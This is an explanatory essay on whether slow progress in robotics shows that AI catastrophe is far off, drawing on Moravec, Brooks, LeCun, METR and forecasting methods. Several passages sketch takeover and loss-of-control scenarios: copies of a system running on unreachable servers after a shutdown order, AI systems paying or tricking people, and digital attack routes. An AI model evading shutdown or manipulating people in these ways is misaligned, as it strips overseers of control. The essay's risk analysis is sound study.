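# Whether progress in robotics tells us when AI could cause a catastrophe

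## The claim that dangerous AI must wait for robots

Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when it could cause a catastrophe, partly because they disagree about whether it would need capable robots. Some think AI cannot become dangerous on a large scale until machines can perceive, move through and handle the physical world about as well as people do. Robots still struggle to clear a table, so these researchers conclude that the danger is at least decades away. Others reply that some ways of causing a catastrophe require only thinking and typing, and that AI systems already do a good deal of both. A government that waits for capable robots before preparing could run out of time if the danger arrives through a computer network instead.

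### Catastrophe, takeover and extinction

In this debate, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control over society. An engineered virus that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, even though most people would survive and no machine would have gained power. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over people. If AI systems ran the payment networks, the power grid and the armed forces, and nobody could overrule them, that would be a takeover even if nobody had died. Extinction, the death of every human being, is the extreme case of catastrophe.

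Loss of control can come earlier than any of these. It means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. For example, a company might order a system to shut down while copies keep running on servers the company cannot reach.

Killing a hundred million people and killing everyone have very different physical requirements. An epidemic can start with a single release, whereas killing everyone would also require reaching submarine crews and people on remote islands. Even if AI systems cannot yet exterminate humanity, it may therefore be quite possible for them to cause a hundred million deaths.

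### Bodies, world models and human-level AI

Embodiment means having a body through which a system perceives and acts on the physical world. A robot vacuum cleaner has a simple form of it, while a chatbot has none. Many theorists think the body helps shape the mind. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), a paper about language models in robotics, summarizes a tradition in cognitive science which holds that thinking depends on feedback between a creature's actions and what it senses as a result.

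A world model is an internal model that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an imagined action. Someone reaching for a full mug knows, before touching it, that tilting it will spill the coffee. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes a robot asked to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. To plan that movement, the robot may need to understand how the physical and social world works, beyond what it could learn from language alone. Researchers still disagree about how much of a world model a system without a body can learn from text.

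Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches people across all or nearly all tasks, but definitions differ on whether physical tasks count. A system that could do any job a person does through a laptop, from tax law to chip design, but could not change a tire would meet only the definitions that leave out physical tasks. Someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years may, without noticing, be predicting when machines will be able to do physical work.

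### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks easy for people, such as handling objects, are hard for machines, while some tasks hard for people are easy for machines. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves. The best robotic system available for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces was complicated and often failed.

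Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had that long to refine the parts of the brain involved. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. People are not very good at it, though this was hard to see before there were computers to compare them with.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argued that a skill's age does not fully explain why it is hard to automate, since basic communication is also an old skill and computers exchange data far faster than people do. Erdil proposed that a skill is hard to automate when it is old and being better at it strongly raised an animal's chances of leaving offspring, as with vision and muscle control. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over much of software engineering and the abstract parts of scientific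 research before it could replace car mechanics, plumbers or surgeons.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox describes a real pattern. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has ever tested it, and that a fair test would need a sample of all tasks. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which leaves out those that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other. Narayanan also recalls that recognizing objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until performance improved sharply around 2012 and people stopped citing it. He calls the belief that robotics must stay hard "false comfort."

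Moravec's paradox gives little support to the idea that dangerous AI must wait for robots, whether Erdil or Narayanan is right. If Erdil is right, machines become good at reasoning first, so whatever harm reasoning alone can do comes before capable robots. If Narayanan is right, today's clumsy robots are a poor guide to the robots of a few years from now. To conclude from the paradox that the danger will be delayed, a skeptic must also assume that reasoning not grounded in bodily experience is too shallow to be dangerous, a claim close to one Moravec made.

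### Where the claim comes from

The argument began with remarks on animal evolution at the end of Moravec (1980), *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, a technical account of a robot rover that steered by camera. Moravec wrote that nearly all natural systems that show anything like intelligence are large animals that move about. Most mollusks are slow and almost blind, but their relatives the octopus and the squid became mobile and evolved good eyes and large brains separately from mammals. Moravec reasoned that moving through a varied world rewards general methods over specialized ones, and that the same pressure ought to work on machines.

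Moravec's early texts are more guarded than the claim people often remember, that robotics had to come before AI. The 1980 remarks suggest that mobility may be "one route" to intelligent machines. Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, called mobile robots the most likely route to solving problems such as common sense, and in the 1991 essay predicted that robotics would bring the fastest progress on the hardest problems. The strong version appears in an online debate on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). There Moravec wrote that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, three founders of AI research, had made a "giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of thought. Moravec held that robots that evolved in stages, as the brain had, would create the "necessary foundation."

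*Mind Children* opens, as Kirkus Reviews quoted it in 1988, with the belief that robots of human intelligence would be common within fifty years, so Moravec was not offering reassurance about dates. The 1991 essay predicts robots that simulate an action before taking it (a world model, in today's vocabulary) in the 2020s, robots that reason in the 2030s, and machines able to replace people in every essential task after 2050. While roboticists worked upward from perception, Moravec expected the conventional AI industry to keep improving reasoning programs separately, until by about 2030 they were "quite superhuman." These programs would still depend on people to feed them tidy information, but they would exist before anyone joined them to a robot, which counts against any rule that danger must wait for bodies.

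The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Rethink Robotics, made a reassuring version of the claim. His essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on the Rethink Robotics blog in November 2014, responded to a run of press articles about malevolent AI. Brooks argued that the recent advances let machines sort inputs into classes, which is only a part of intelligence. A program that can label cats does not know what a cat is, and it wants nothing. The Roomba, perhaps the most independent robot at the time, does not know that humans exist and treats a person as another obstacle.

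Brooks then listed what a malevolent AI would need to succeed: a direct understanding of the world, a deep understanding of humans to outwit them, and "dexterous hands and/or other tools that could out manipulate people." He thought each of these was much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a tree branch, which engineers had only just managed after a century of flight, and that all of them together would most likely take centuries.

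The conclusion has two weaknesses. First, the list includes "and/or other tools." If those tools can include software, bank accounts or hired people, the list no longer requires a robot. Second, the estimate of centuries does not follow from the evidence in the essay. Brooks cites a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than laypeople, and takes it to show that "no one knows." That is as much a reason to distrust an estimate of centuries as an estimate of twenty years. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, later warned that "intelligence" has so many meanings that predicting when it will arrive is fraught with danger. Moravec and Brooks both thought intelligence would come through robotics, yet their dates differed by a factor of several, so accepting that robots come first does not tell anyone how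 long the wait will be.

In a February 2016 Facebook post, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and put any risk at least "another few decades" off. The text survives in a rebuttal, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016). LeCun's post argued that robots taking over the world, "Terminator style," would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a huge engine and no brakes. It then proposed building a narrow AI solely to destroy any malevolent general one. LeCun wrapped the post in a mock tag saying it was not really serious, but Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, took only that proposal as a joke and the rest as sincere.

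The post never argues that an AI needs a body to do harm. It uses robots to illustrate what people worried about AI have in mind, and Muehlhauser objected more to that illustration than to the timeline. He agreed that the risk was probably decades away. He and others feared that a capable system could do damage while pursuing some goal, without any malice. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought that a decision maker connected "through the Internet to all the world's information" and to most of our infrastructure could affect humanity irreversibly. Russell's description doesn't include a robot body. LeCun has since made a more substantial argument, that systems trained mainly on text lack an adequate world model.

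### Software agents and household robots in 2026

A decade after that exchange, AI is much further ahead in computer work than in physical work. The nonprofit METR tests AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. It times human experts on each task and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. By May 2026 the newest agents had exceeded the range the test could measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a warning that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published newer measurements for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, though they do worse than people when the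 work calls for judgment. METR's earlier tasks, mostly in software, were tidier than ordinary jobs. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found robots delivering food in several cities and picking goods in warehouses, but most household tasks had not left the laboratory, and no robot had attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts robots' success rate on real household tasks at 12%. The humanoid NEO, made by 1X, has tendon-driven hands that sense touch, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. It sells for $20,000, and an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Computerra.

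### Three reasons robots might matter

The claim that dangerous AI must wait for robots combines three ideas: that robots are evidence of intelligence, that they are a means of doing harm, and that AI systems need them to last without people. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

Robots may matter as evidence of how intelligent AI is. On this argument, a system that cannot load a dishwasher does not understand the world well enough to plan anything terrible in it, and slow progress in robotics is a symptom of something missing in AI generally. Brooks's remarks about the Roomba and Moravec's talk of a foundation both fit this argument. We can test it by checking whether AI systems without bodies also lack the skills that a catastrophe would call for, such as finding flaws in software, planning over long periods or deceiving people. A robot's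 failure with a dishwasher might come from poor hands, slow motors or a shortage of robot training data, none of which would hold back a system that works through a keyboard.

Robots may also matter as a means of doing harm, because someone or something has to act on the physical world before anyone dies. A brilliant AI system might know exactly how to make a weapon but be unable to lift a test tube. A route is a sequence of steps from an AI capability to a catastrophe, together with the skills each step needs. To test whether a route depends on robots, we check whether each physical step requires one or whether a networked machine or a person could do it. People might do it because an AI system paid or tricked them, or because they wanted to cause the harm themselves and used the AI system as an adviser.

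The remaining argument is that AI systems need robots to last without people. Computers need electricity and must be replaced as they wear out, and people do most of the physical work of supplying the power and making the replacements. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, expected computers to automate most handling of information but leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport to people. An AI system that killed everyone before robots could take over that work would soon stop running too. Self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died, therefore does seem to require very capable machines of some kind. The strength of the argument depends on how much of the industrial economy those machines would have to run, and how soon.

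Only some catastrophes would require robots that can maintain data centers. An AI system that ruled over living people could leave the repairs to them, and a person who used an AI system to design a virus might not care whether the data centers kept running afterward.

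## What a milestone must do to time a danger

Anyone who says that dangerous AI is decades away because capable robots are decades away treats capable robots as a milestone whose approach shows how near the danger is. Flood forecasters have milestones that work well. Suppose high water takes about nine hours to travel from a river gauge to a town downstream. When the water at the gauge passes a marked level, the town has about nine hours to move people uphill.

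### Four conditions for a good clock

The town can rely on the gauge because floods rarely arrive without passing it, the delay stays close to nine hours, anyone can read the level, and nine hours is long enough to evacuate. A milestone for AI needs the same four properties: the danger rarely comes before it, the gap between the two is fairly stable, people can tell when it has happened, and it leaves enough lead time to prepare. If a tributary joined the river below the gauge, a storm over the tributary could flood the town while the gauge showed a normal level. Similarly, someone who watches only robots could miss a danger that does not depend on them.

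Economists can check whether the time between a warning sign and a banking crisis is stable, because there have been many crises. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012) compared early warning indicators (EWIs) across 27 economies and 25 crises. The share of income that borrowers spend on repaying debt predicted crises extremely well in the final year but less well further ahead. Credit's rise above its long-term trend, relative to the size of the economy, predicted crises consistently up to five years ahead. Nobody can run this comparison for AI, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Anyone who thinks capable robots will come a particular number of years before the danger has to justify that number by explaining how the danger would work.

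Robots do better on being easy to observe, because anyone can see whether a robot has put the dishes away, while people can argue for years about whether a chatbot understands anything. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes questioning a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Two of them answered, naming a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require working out what a word like "it" refers to. Within months a new method had raised the best score on the puzzles from between 50 and 60% to about 70%. The dishwasher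 prediction was much safer, and robots still fail at most household chores in 2026. But anyone who had taken the dishwasher task as a measure of AI in general would have missed how fast machines were improving at language.

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that no milestone short of human-level AI will make everyone agree that it is time to act. He bases this on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody did. Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking panicky, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by letting everyone leave without embarrassment. He expects signs of approaching human-level AI to be like the smoke, because somebody will always be able to explain them away. Even the people closest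 to a breakthrough can misjudge when it will come. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and he and his brother flew two years later.

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that people often ignore real fire alarms too. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat among calm actors stayed in the room even while an alarm rang. The summary of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, points out that the public didn't wait for one decisive moment before worrying about the ozone hole, climate change or nuclear weapons. Concern grew as evidence piled up and a few people risked embarrassment by speaking early. Grace accepts that the fear of looking foolish slows this down. Her account fits the history of other dangers better than Yudkowsky's and gives people less reason to look for a single milestone, but a response that builds slowly has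 to start long before the danger arrives.

Lead time is the weak point of an otherwise careful proposal by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. In *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020, Etzioni listed four "canaries" that would warn of human-level AI: a program that frames its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, an AI that can do a doctor's whole job, and an AI that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He said that once AI reached one of these milestones, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. In *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the canaries would be good signs, but only because human-level AI would be close by then, leaving little time to do anything. He compared Etzioni's plan to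 cutting the budget for disease control until a local outbreak begins. Chatbots have since learned to hold substantive conversations, so by Etzioni's rule, work on off-switches should already be under way.

People must also finish preparing before the danger becomes unstoppable, which may happen well before anyone gets hurt. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo calls this moment the point of no return. AI systems might earn so much money that their owners and customers block every attempt to slow their spread, years before any system does serious harm. A milestone two years before the harm could then come too late. Yudkowsky borrows Stuart Russell's example that if astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, nobody would suggest waiting twenty-nine years before thinking about it.

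### Necessary conditions, leading indicators and lagging indicators

A necessary condition is something the danger cannot happen without. If capable robots are necessary for any AI catastrophe, and they are thirty years away, then catastrophe is at least thirty years away. This valid inference is the best use a skeptic can make of robots, but it gives only an earliest date. The catastrophe might follow the robots by a week or by a century, so even a true necessary condition can be a poor guide to timing once it is close.

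A leading indicator usually changes before the danger arrives, whether or not the danger depends on it. Sailors can use a falling barometer to predict a storm, even though it doesn't cause the storm. A lagging indicator changes only after the event. OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, gives the number of injuries as an example. An employer who tracked only injuries would not learn that a saw needed a guard until it had hurt someone.

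Capable robots could turn out to be a lagging indicator of danger. If AI systems become good researchers before capable robots exist, they could help engineers build those robots, which would then appear some time after the research skills that make other kinds of harm possible. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes a similar argument against expecting AI to speed up the world economy before it becomes dangerous. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850, far too late to warn of the conquest. Kokotajlo does not rely heavily on the analogy, and a single historical case cannot show which order AI will follow, but it does show that a vast shift in power can come before the economic change that people later associate with it.

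In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone took up Etzioni's idea and proposed a systematic way to look for leading indicators. Researchers ask experts what AI still cannot do, map which abilities would help bring about which others, and watch the abilities that the largest number of others depend on. Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for human-level AI by interviewing 25 experts, and picked out two abilities: forming abstract, symbol-like representations, and storing knowledge so that a system can retrieve and revise it. They drew the map themselves and present it as one of many possible maps, so the two abilities are only candidates. They defined human-level AI by cognitive measures, and manual skill does not appear on the map.

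The canary method also requires researchers to say which event a canary is meant to predict. An ability that many others depend on may be a good sign that human-level AI is coming but a poor sign of an engineered epidemic, which might need only a few abilities. Moravec's claim that intelligence must grow out of perception and movement implies that most other abilities depend on those two. If he were right, progress in robotics would be a leading indicator for nearly everything else.

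### The last skill and the first route

On the definitions that include physical tasks, human-level AI arrives when the last skill arrives. In mathematical terms, the date of human-level AI is the maximum of the dates on which AI acquires each human skill:

T(human-level AI) = the latest date among all skills

A route to catastrophe needs only some of those skills, and it becomes technically possible when the last of them arrives. For a route r,

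T(r) = the latest date among the skills that r needs

The latest date in a smaller set cannot be later than the latest date in the larger set that contains it, so no route opens after human-level AI. There are also several routes, and the danger begins when any one of them opens:

T(danger) = the earliest T(r) among all routes

Suppose AI reaches human level at programming in 2028, at persuasion in 2030, at scientific research in 2034 and at dexterity in 2050. These dates are invented, and the routes below are much simpler than real ones would be.

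| Route | Skills it needs | Technically possible in |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on computer networks | Programming, persuasion | 2030 |
| Weapon that people build on an AI system's instructions | Persuasion, research | 2034 |
| Attack by robots | Programming, dexterity | 2050 |

In this example, human-level AI arrives in 2050 and the danger begins in 2030. If robot dexterity is delayed to 2080, so is human-level AI, but the danger still begins in 2030. If persuasion is delayed to 2040 instead, the danger begins in 2040 and human-level AI still arrives in 2050. A forecaster should therefore watch persuasion, because news about robot hands is irrelevant until the other routes have been open for a long time.

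A robotics milestone and the ability to cause a catastrophe arrive together only if every route to catastrophe needs the skill that arrives last. A skeptic who uses robots to time the danger must therefore show that every serious route needs dexterity, because a single route without it could open earlier. Kokotajlo also puts the burden of proof on those who expect two events to coincide. He lists many ways in which AI could bring about a point of no return before the economy speeds up, and observes that the more ways there are, the likelier it is that at least one comes early. Those who disagree have to show that the point of no return and the speedup need closely related skills and would follow from them after about the same delay.

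The derivation assumes that no route needs more than human ability at anything, but some might. Bringing down the defenses of a whole country could require hacking far beyond what any person can do, and that might come after human-level AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a point about three hypothetical traits that weakens this objection. By the time AI has the last trait, researchers have had years to improve the first two, so those are probably far above human level. In the example, programming would have had 22 years to improve before dexterity arrived, so a route that needed only superhuman programming might still open well before 2050.

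The skills might also arrive almost together, perhaps because a general breakthrough improves them all at once. The danger would then begin at about the same time as human-level AI, and the arrival of capable robots would indicate the date nearly accurately but give almost no warning. Kokotajlo notes this possibility in his argument about economic growth, which would also come too late to be a warning in that case.

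### Why skill is not enough

An open route to catastrophe may never be used. Skilled locksmiths could burgle most houses in a town, but most houses are not burgled. For an AI system to cause a catastrophe, someone must want it to, or the system itself must pursue a goal that leads there. The attacker needs access to the relevant computers, materials or people. The system must be in use outside the laboratory, and organizations can be slow to adopt it. For example, in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander gives only even odds that AI will do half of all knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of those jobs. The attack must also get past defenses, which may improve with AI too.

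Any of these can delay the danger until after human-level AI, or prevent it altogether. In the invented example, companies might repair their software so quickly after 2030 that the network attack never succeeds, and laboratories might guard the ingredients for a weapon so closely that nobody ever builds it. The earliest catastrophe might then come in 2060, ten years after capable robots. Kokotajlo also concedes that the point of no return might come years after economic growth takes off. The derivation therefore shows only that a forecaster cannot use the date of human-level AI as a lower limit on the date of the danger, not that the danger comes first. The chance of a catastrophe between the opening of the first route and the arrival of robots depends on how likely one is in each of those years.

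### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose that routes needing only digital skills carry the same chance of catastrophe, h, every year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h. The chance of getting through n years is that number multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of a catastrophe before a robot milestone n years away is

1 − (1 − h)^n

The table shows two values of h and two distances to the milestone. The rates are illustrations, not estimates. The forecasts behind the figures of 10 and 50 years are in the later discussion of whether AI systems could survive without people.

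| Yearly risk h | Robots in 10 years | Robots in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 18% | about 64% |
| 0.1% | about 1% | about 5% |

If digital routes to catastrophe carry a yearly risk of 2%, learning that robots are 50 years away instead of 10 is no reason to relax. The delay makes a catastrophe before robots far more likely, because it adds forty years in which one could happen. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the same delay raises the chance from about 1% to about 5%, which is still high for an event that could kill a large part of humanity. The 50-year chance stays below 1% only if the yearly risk is no more than about one in 5,000. A distant robot milestone is therefore reassuring only to someone who already thinks digital routes carry almost no risk, and the reassurance comes from that low risk.

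Two people can therefore agree about when robots will be able to clean a kitchen and still disagree about whether to worry. Their dispute is about h, including how capable AI systems are at the skills that digital routes require, who would misuse the systems, whether the systems might act against their makers' wishes, and how good the defenses are.

Uncertainty about h can substantially raise the estimated long-term risk. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is probably 0.1%, but allows one chance in ten that it is 2%, should put the 50-year risk at about 11%, more than double the figure for 0.1% alone. A skeptic who is only fairly sure that digital routes are harmless therefore has to include the chance of being wrong in the estimate.

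A constant h is a simplification. The risk would probably rise as AI systems improved and could fall as defenses caught up, so the formula would need a separate h for each year. The years are also not independent, since a narrowly avoided disaster might frighten governments into acting. But the simple version shows why a milestone is not guaranteed to exist. If the chance of a catastrophe stays the same from year to year, the last safe year looks just like the ones before it. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared the wait for AI to rolling a 20-sided die until it comes up 1. Before every roll, even the one that comes up 1, the player expects to need 20 more.

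### Late warnings and false alarms

People could respond to all this by acting on every worrying sign, but they would often act for nothing. Drehmann and Juselius set out the choice for a regulator who can make banks hold extra capital before a possible crisis. The extra capital costs something whether or not the crisis comes, and if it does come, the capital prevents part of the loss. When the regulator has no useful warning signal, acting pays if

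(chance of crisis) × (share of loss prevented) × (loss) > cost of precaution

The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit a year and would prevent a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe costing 1,000 units. It is worth its cost whenever the yearly risk is above 0.5%. That makes it well worth buying at the illustrative rate of 2% but not at 0.1%, although a cheaper or more effective precaution could still be worth buying at 0.1%. The arrival date of robots matters to this calculation only if it affects the yearly risk.

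A useful signal lets the regulator do better than always acting or never acting, but the regulator still has to decide how strong the signal must be before acting. A lower bar catches more crises but produces more false alarms. The bar should be low when crises do great harm and precautions impose little burden. Waiting for capable robots sets an extremely high bar. It would produce almost no false alarms about digital dangers, because by then AI would clearly be powerful, but it would miss every catastrophe that came first.

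Skeptics have good reasons to care about false alarms. Etzioni worried that speculation about superintelligence distracts governments from harms that AI is already doing, such as discrimination in credit scoring and criminal sentencing. He also objected that a bad enough outcome can seem to justify action however unlikely it is, as in Pascal's wager. The calculation above answers that objection only when someone gives a serious estimate of the probability and a finite estimate of the loss. Drehmann and Juselius point out that politicians who intervene too early in a boom draw criticism while everyone else is still making money, and that this criticism can weaken the measures before the crisis arrives. They therefore look for signals at most five years before a crisis. They also want at least one year's notice, because banks have a year to comply with some capital rules and the data arrive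 late.

A missed catastrophe and a false alarm are not equally easy to recover from, and false alarms also differ in the harm they do. If a government makes hospitals rehearse a week without computers and no attack comes, it has wasted some staff time, and the rehearsals would still help in an ordinary power cut. If it halts AI research for ten years by mistake, it may delay treatments for many diseases, and patients would die in the meantime. Measures that take few resources and are easy to reverse are therefore worth taking on weak evidence, while a long halt needs much stronger evidence. Governments can agree in advance on what evidence should trigger each measure, and Grace suggests that people could deliberately build fire alarms of this kind. Progress in robotics is a sensible trigger for precautions against robots, but precautions against digital attacks need triggers that measure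 digital skill.

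## Whether weak robots show that AI is not intelligent enough to be dangerous

Some skeptics take weak robots as a sign that AI understands too little of the world to plan a catastrophe by any means. If they are right, progress in robotics is a good guide to when AI could cause a catastrophe, even one that involves no robots, and there is no need to measure digital skill separately.

Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of this view. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In late 2025 he left Meta to start AMI Labs, which builds world models and has raised more than a billion dollars. He therefore has a financial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end, though he had already been working on the alternative for about fifteen years.

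### LeCun's argument step by step

LeCun has not set out the whole argument in one place, but his statements between March and October 2026 supply each step:

1. A system must be intelligent to be dangerous.
2. To be intelligent, a system needs a world model, which it must learn from sensory data such as video, because text leaves out too much.
3. Machines still cannot do housework or drive anywhere a person could, so large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, lack a world model.
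4. LLMs are therefore not dangerous.

LeCun stated both the first step and the conclusion of this argument in a March interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt. Discussing scenarios in which AI threatens humanity as a whole, he said that since he did not consider LLMs intelligent, he did not "see them as dangerous" (Knees and Holtermann 2026, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*).

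LeCun explained the second step in an April lecture, which Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) summarizes. A system with a world model can imagine several actions, predict the result of each and pick the best. He said that almost none of today's AI agents can do this.

The case against text depends on how the models learn. An LLM learns to predict the next word, and it can score every word in its vocabulary because the list is finite, but video has no such list. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports an example LeCun gave at a conference in Paris in July, of a camera panning across a room. Nobody can know every detail that will come into view, so a model that has to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun told the interviewer Gamble that he spent ten years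 trying this method and failing.

AMI Labs instead uses a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). A JEPA model turns a scene into a compact description that leaves out unpredictable details, then predicts how that description will change. If someone lets go of a pen balanced upright on a hand, the model should predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction. LeCun says the company's video models can already detect when something physically impossible happens.

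LeCun repeats the third step most often. In April, after listing AI systems that write code and pass the bar exam, he asked, "But where is my domestic robot?" (*AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field*, The Brown Daily Herald, 2026). In July he called LLMs "completely useless" on signals from cameras and industrial sensors (*LeCun at RAISE*, French Tech Journal, 2026). In Seoul in October, he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training. He added that nobody has built a "level five" car, one that needs no human driver on any road in any conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in hours (Nam, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026).

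The conclusion applies only to LLMs. LeCun told his Brown audience that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. He thought that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. The reassurance would therefore end once someone built a good world model, which might not require a robot. AMI's models learn from video, and LeCun expects their first uses to be in controlling factories and engines. On his theory, an AI system could gain the understanding LLMs lack from recordings while robot hands stayed clumsy. Capable household robots would then arrive only after AI had gained that understanding.

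### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun often supports the second step with a calculation. 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes the version he gave in November, and Gamble's interview gives the source of the figure for vision.

A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each takes about three bytes to store:

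20 × 10^12 tokens × 3 bytes = 6 × 10^13 bytes

With 30 trillion tokens, which LeCun says would be nearly all the public text on the internet, the total is 9 × 10^13, and he rounds it to 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibers, and each fiber carries about one byte a second, so two eyes deliver about 2 million bytes a second:

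16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes = 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

A small child has therefore taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as there is in the text used to train the largest language models. LeCun adds that a person would need around 400,000 years to read all that text, which is about right at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

The arithmetic is sound. Measured in bytes, a model that has read most of the internet has had about as much experience as a preschooler, though people may assume it has had vastly more than any human being. The comparison also gives a good reason to expect a system trained mostly on text to be bad at handling objects, because a child sees things fall, roll and spill all the time, and most text doesn't describe such events.

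Bytes measure the size of a signal, however, not how much anyone can learn from it. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, equal to 2.4 billion tokens or about 55 years of full-time reading. LeCun accepts that video is highly repetitive but thinks it is still dense with information about how the world works. He may be right, but the byte count doesn't show whether he is. Children who are born blind receive almost none of the 10^14 bytes of visual data, and they still grow up to reason, plan and understand cause and effect. They learn a great deal through touch, hearing and movement, so their case does not refute the idea that minds need sensory experience. It does suggest that these abilities don't depend on the quantity of visual data.

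A child also starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, as Moravec stressed, so four years of seeing are only part of what produced the child's abilities. The calculation also treats LLMs as if they trained on text alone. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that LeCun himself, speaking in Seoul, described them as good at capturing the knowledge in text, images and video. Even if he is right that text alone will never produce human-level AI, that conclusion may not apply to the models that companies now sell.

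The comparison also undermines the argument that an AI must understand the physical world well to be dangerous. The child and the language model have received about the same amount of data but learned very different things from it. A language model may be less reliable than a four-year-old about what happens to a dropped cup and still write excellent software. It is therefore a greater threat to computer networks than the child, who understands physics better but cannot write a computer virus.

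### What stops a robot

The third step takes the absence of good robots as a sign that AI is not very intelligent. That inference works only if a capable AI would already have given us good robots, and Rodney Brooks gives detailed reasons to doubt this. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to replace human manual workers at any time within decades. Edwards (2025), in *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills*, covered the essay as an attack on the humanoid industry.

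Brooks's main reason is touch. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip, and researchers have found fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch. He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she repeatedly fails to pick up a match and takes about four times as long to light one.

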